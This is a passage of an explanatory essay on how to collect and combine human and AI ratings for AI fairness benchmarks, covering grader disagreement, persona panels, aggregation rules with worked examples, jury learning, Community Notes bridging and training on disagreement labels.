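People and AI graders may also resolve their doubts differently. If torn people say "unfair" and an equally torn grader says "fair", they will appear to disagree about the answer even though they agree that it is borderline. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as graders of toxic comments. Standard validation selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for indeterminacy.

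Their formula assumes that all raters have the same error rates and the same tendencies when torn between ratings. That is doubtful for political answers, where a torn opponent might lean towards "unfair" and a torn supporter towards "fair". Collecting response sets directly, or adding a "both are reasonable" option, is safer than estimating those sets from forced choices.

Response sets also don't resolve a dispute between people who are certain, such as a supporter who accepts only "fair" and an opponent who accepts only "unfair". If the developer counted a grader as correct whenever anyone accepted its verdict, the grader could choose verdicts at random on all 40 contested answers in the earlier example and always be counted as correct. The developer should instead record how many people in each camp accept each verdict.

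### Do mixed panels and personas reproduce human disagreement?

If one AI grader can't represent a divided public, several might seem more promising, since AI graders also disagree with each other. The six that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared had an alpha close to zero on whether advice in regulated fields was safe. On the same English responses, their alpha was 0.54 for whether the chatbot explained its decision but only 0.13 for whether it gave enough warnings. For overtly harmful requests, it was 0.03 on cultural sensitivity. Agreement was generally better on criteria that graders could tie to explicit wording, as it often is for people.

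In their manual review of English and Hindi responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. It rated one response unsafe in Hindi for lacking warnings, but rated the English version safe even though it lacked them too. This is particularly worrying for fair hearing, because a grader with this weakness could easily overlook the arguments that the voting-age reply leaves out.

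Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that different models don't share a definition of safety, and that adding more graders may add variability instead of reliability. A panel of different models can therefore disagree about as much as people do, but for different reasons. Suppose ten AI graders split seven to three on 40 of the 100 voting-age answers, just as the ten people did. Their alpha could match the human one. But if the models split over long caveats and the people over political slant, only about 16 of the models' 40 contested answers would also have divided the people, the overlap expected by chance.

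Personas are meant to fix this by telling each grader whose view to take. There is little direct evidence on persona panels for fairness ratings, and it is not encouraging. Hu and Collier's work and the LeWiDi competition suggested that personas and demographic details predict an individual's ratings poorly. DeliberationBank is the closest test because it gave its AI graders the person's own opinion on the question, which is more specific than a persona. Even so, the correlations between the graders' scores and that person's scores stayed below 0.4.

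A persona panel may also make each camp too uniform. Three copies of a model with the prompt "You oppose votes at 16" are closer to one opponent rating three times than to three opponents. Members of real groups disagree with each other much more, as the chatbot safety study found when it measured low alphas within demographic groups.

Before using personas, a developer should test them on people whose ratings are known. Opponent personas should predict real opponents' ratings better than supporter personas do, and a persona based on one opponent's writing should predict that person's ratings better than it predicts other opponents' ratings. Personas that pass only the first test may show which side would object to an answer, but not how many people on that side would. Personas that fail both tests can still suggest arguments that an answer may have left out, because a person can check each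 suggestion against the text.

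## How should disagreeing ratings be turned into a score?

Suppose ten people rate the fairness of two models' answers to the same questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Seven hold the majority view on the issue and three hold the minority view.

| Average score from | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Seven majority raters | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Three minority raters | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| All ten raters | 3.82 | 3.77 |

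On the same ratings, Model X ranks first by overall mean, but Model Y ranks first by lowest group mean, at 3.7 against 2.0 for Model X. To choose between the rankings, a developer has to decide how far one group's satisfaction can make up for another group's dissatisfaction.

### Six rules for combining ratings

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all raters | 3.82 | 3.77 | X |
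| Majority vote between the models | 7 votes | 3 votes | X |
| Equal weight for each group | 3.30 | 3.75 | Y |
| Lowest group mean | 2.0 | 3.7 | Y |
| Mean minus half the gap between groups | 2.52 | 3.72 | Y |
| Publish the whole distribution | No single score | No single score | Neither |

(The vote count assumes that each rater votes for the model their group scored higher.)

The mean gives every rater's points equal weight, so gains for some people can cancel losses for others. The seven majority raters give X an average of 0.8 points more than Y, or 5.6 points in total. The three minority raters give it an average of 1.7 points less, or 5.1 points in total. X therefore wins by 0.5 points, or 0.05 per person. Raters could easily reverse such a small margin by exaggerating their dislike of X. If the minority raters lowered their average rating of X from 2.0 to 1.8, Y would take the lead.

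Exaggeration doesn't affect a majority vote, because the vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. X would still win 7–3 even if the majority barely preferred it and the minority thought it was appalling. A developer who wants to win under this rule can ignore the minority.

If each group gets equal weight, each minority rater has more than twice the influence of a majority rater. That is defensible if the aim is to check whether each side is treated fairly, but the result depends on how the groups are defined. If the majority were divided into three subgroups with the same average scores, it would have three quarters of the weight, and X would lead by 3.95 to 3.78.

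The lowest group mean scores a model by the ratings of whichever group rates it worst, so a developer can't offset that group's low ratings with high ratings from everyone else. But a tiny group can determine the score. Suppose an eleventh rater, in a group of their own, objects to any answer that gives reasons for both sides, and gives Y a 1 and X a 3. The lowest group means are now 1.0 for Y and 2.0 for X, so one person has reversed the ranking.

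The lowest group mean is also unreliable when groups are small, even if every rater is reasonable. Suppose ten groups of three raters are drawn from populations that would each give a model 3.7 on average, and individual raters' averages within each population have a standard deviation of 0.6. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten group means will be about 3.2. A minimum group size reduces this problem but excludes the smallest minorities from the score. The developer should still publish those groups' ratings, with the number of raters in each.

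Subtracting a penalty for spread treats equality between groups as valuable in itself. If the penalty is too large, a model's score can rise when its ratings fall. With a penalty equal to the whole gap, X scores 3.82 − 2.6, or 1.22. If the majority's average then fell from 4.6 to 3.6, X's score would rise to 1.52, although no one rated it higher. In this example, lower majority ratings raise the score whenever the penalty exceeds 0.7 points for each point of gap.

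Bland answers can score well under all three rules that put Y first. Suppose a Model Z responds to every question with "People disagree about this, and it is for you to decide." If both groups give it 3.8 because it offends nobody, it beats Y on equal weighting, lowest group mean and the spread penalty. The best protection is to score each rubric item separately. Model Z might deserve a high score for respect, but it should score low on fair hearing because it gives no reasons for any position.

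The last option is to publish how often raters gave each score and let readers judge. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies a similar idea to training models, aiming to match the spread of people's values instead of assuming a single right answer. But like a soft label, the distribution for the whole panel doesn't show who gave the low scores, so the developer should publish each group's distribution too. Readers will probably also want a ranking, and each company can then quote whichever summary makes its model look best.

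### How much weight makes X win?

The mean, equal weighting and the lowest group mean can all be written as weighted averages of the two groups. If *w* is the majority's share of the weight, then

score for X = 4.6*w* + 2.0(1 − *w*)

score for Y = 3.8*w* + 3.7(1 − *w*)

The two models' scores are equal when *w*, the majority's weight, is 0.68. The mean sets *w* at 0.7, so X scores slightly higher. Weighting the groups equally sets *w* at 0.5, and using the lowest group mean sets it at 0, because each model's lower average comes from the minority.

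The overall mean therefore depends heavily on recruitment. If the panel had six majority and four minority raters, and each group's opinions stayed the same, Y would score higher than X, by 3.76 to 3.56. If the developer recruited ten raters at random from a population split 70–30, the standard error of the difference between X and Y would be about 0.36, seven times the difference itself. The developer would need about 2,000 raters to distinguish the two models reliably by their means, whereas the minority's preference for Y is much easier to detect.

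For a third-person item with detailed anchors, the mean is a sensible default, since most deviations from it should be mistakes. For a first-person item such as "Was your view fairly represented?", the lowest group mean seems the better headline figure, provided each group is large enough. A model shouldn't earn a high score for representing people's views just because the people it represents well outnumber the others. The overall mean should appear beside the lowest group mean, so that readers can see how much raising the minority's ratings lowered the majority's.

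### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the choice of weights explicit by asking the developer to choose a jury. Their system classifies online comments as toxic or not, and works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would score a new comment.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals.
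3. Draw 100 juries at random from the raters who fit that description.
4. Predict each juror's score and calculate every jury's mean.
5. Report the median of the 100 means as the verdict.

The median protects the verdict from an unusual draw of jurors or a few bad predictions. But each jury's score is an ordinary mean, so a minority within the jury can still be outweighed. If the developer used 12-person juries to compare X and Y, X would win only if at least nine jurors were from the majority.

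The system was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version that knew the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

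Gordon and his team asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, the moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as there would have been using the original dataset. Their juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. The reversed decisions mostly involved more divisive comments, on which two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

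The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of changing the jury. Gordon and colleagues compared their system with a different, less accurate classifier, so some decisions may have changed because the predictions were better. Running jury learning twice, once with the dataset's original mix of raters and once with the moderators' mix, would isolate the effect of the mix. The study also doesn't show that the new decisions were more acceptable to the communities.

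With jury learning, a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, as the researchers acknowledge. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries. Their software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would help critics see how much the verdict depends on the developer's choice of jurors.

### Community Notes and bridging

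Jury learning needs to know which groups the raters belong to. Bridging algorithms infer people's viewpoints from their ratings and reward content that people with opposing viewpoints both like. The best-known example is Community Notes, which began at Twitter under the name Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts each rating with the formula

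*r̂*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here *r̂*ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this user is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the user's viewpoint and the note's slant, and their product is positive when their signs match and negative when they differ. The algorithm uses *i*ₙ, the note's appeal beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain, as the note's score.

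The method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a large grid of ratings with a few numbers for each user and each note. Nobody tells the algorithm what the viewpoints are. It searches for the values that minimise

Σ(*r*ᵤₙ − *r̂*ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The first part is the prediction error, and the rest penalises large values. Because the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on viewpoint and slant, the algorithm fits the ratings as far as it can with viewpoint before using *i*ₙ. If only one side likes a note, slant accounts for most of its support. A note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

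We can apply the formula to Models X and Y by treating each model as a note and converting its scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the algorithm places the majority raters at a viewpoint of 1 and the minority raters at −1, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.5. If we ignore the penalties, the following values fit the ratings exactly.

| | Majority rating | Minority rating | Slant (*f*ₙ) | Bridging score (*i*ₙ) |
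|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Model Y | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.0125 | 0.1875 |

For example, the prediction for a minority rater of X is 0.5 + 0.075 − 0.325 = 0.25. Y scores higher because the algorithm attributes much of X's support to its slant. In this simple case, the bridging score is the midpoint between the two groups' ratings minus 0.5, so it ranks the models the same way as equal weighting. The match won't be exact in real data, because the algorithm estimates the viewpoints and the penalties shrink all the values.

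Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the method in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw a note the algorithm had selected were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Republicans rated notes selected by the algorithm about 10 percentage points more helpful than those selected by simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

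However, Twitter used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that does best in such a comparison often looks better than it is. In a second survey of 15,935 users, the reduction was 26%. That survey included some notes that scored too low to be shown publicly and none chosen by the 84% rule, so it can't confirm the algorithm's advantage over that rule. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the algorithm's notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. A note can therefore score well on bridging and still appeal to one side much more than the other.

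The original algorithm also calculated provisional results, removed raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time, and ran again. Together with a filter on people who had written poor notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filtering was meant to limit the influence of careless or malicious users, but in a fairness panel the 66% rule would pose the same risk to dissenters as the disagreement check in DICES.

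Organised campaigns may be able to lower the score of a useful community note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes tow center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note, which refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, already had "helpful" status but lost it about a day after the appeal. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but the reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. A benchmark can largely avoid the problem by recruiting its own raters and assigning answers to them at random.

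A fairness score based on bridging can also miss the objections of a group whose members fall on both sides of the largest division among raters. The original algorithm used a single dimension of viewpoint, which in practice will reflect that division. If left and right both like an answer that insults teenagers, the algorithm will treat it as broadly acceptable, even if seventeen-year-olds on both sides object.

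### Training on majority labels and on disagreement

Developers can also use ratings to train a model, so the rule for combining them may affect how the model behaves as well as its score. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated the toxicity and four other qualities of five AI responses to prompts about gender. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and the raters' scores differed on 85.3% of them.

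The researchers turned the five-point toxicity ratings into training data in five ways. They used each version to train "uncensored" versions of seven small open models with direct preference optimisation. This method makes a model more likely to produce responses like those people rated better, and less likely to produce ones like those they rated worse. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' new responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

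| Training data | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

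The results only partly support this conclusion, because averaging, which also erases the disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average still preserves some information about how strongly raters felt. If three raters give a response 5, 4 and 1, the average is 3.3, but no score has a majority. The researchers broke such ties at random. With about three raters and five possible scores, ties must have been common, which could explain why majority vote did little better than using one rater's score.

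The amount of data is another possible explanation. The full dataset has about three times as many ratings as the majority version has labels. Requiring unanimity would leave only about 260 responses, so the poor result in the last row may only reflect a lack of training data. The researchers equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't report doing so here. Averaging and majority vote both produce one label per response, so the gap between them is harder to attribute to the amount of data.

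The study also measured toxicity, defined on its form as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups. That is close to a respect item but has little to do with neutrality or fair hearing. Two experts checked the AI grader on only 50 responses, with 85% agreement. Nobody asked the minority raters whether they preferred the models trained on every rating, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent their views better.

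In this experiment, the raters' gender mattered less than the rule for combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084.

### What a benchmark should publish

A fairness benchmark should publish enough for readers to apply a different rule and see whether the ranking changes.

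| Publish | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Sampling of raters | How the developer recruited raters, how many came from each side, and whom it removed and why |
| Label frequencies | How often each group used each score, for every rubric item and model |
| Alpha with its interval | The distance function, and whether the interval covers new answers, new raters or both |
| Agreement within and between groups | Both figures, with the number of raters in each group |
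| Combining rule | The groups, their weights, any minimum size, and whether the developer chose these before seeing the scores |
| Rankings under other rules | At least the overall mean, equal weighting and the lowest group mean |

Readers need to know how much raters within each group agree, because a group mean can hide as much disagreement as an overall mean. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, alpha for toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals, so neither group's mean describes a shared opinion. A highly reliable panel average wouldn't reveal this disagreement.

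The developer should test whether the rankings change with different raters, as well as with different scoring rules. One method is to draw new panels at random from the existing raters, as a bootstrap does with answers, and report how often each model comes first. In the example, X would lose its lead on the overall mean in many of those panels. The minority's preference for Y would be more stable, but three people are too few to establish what the wider minority thinks.

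A benchmark can also report the weight at which two models swap ranks. X and Y swap when the majority gets 68% of the weight, so readers who would give it less can see that Y scores higher. Some comparisons don't depend on the weight. A model that averaged 4.7 with the majority and 3.8 with the minority would beat X and Y in both groups, and it would rank first under every rule in the table that produces a score.
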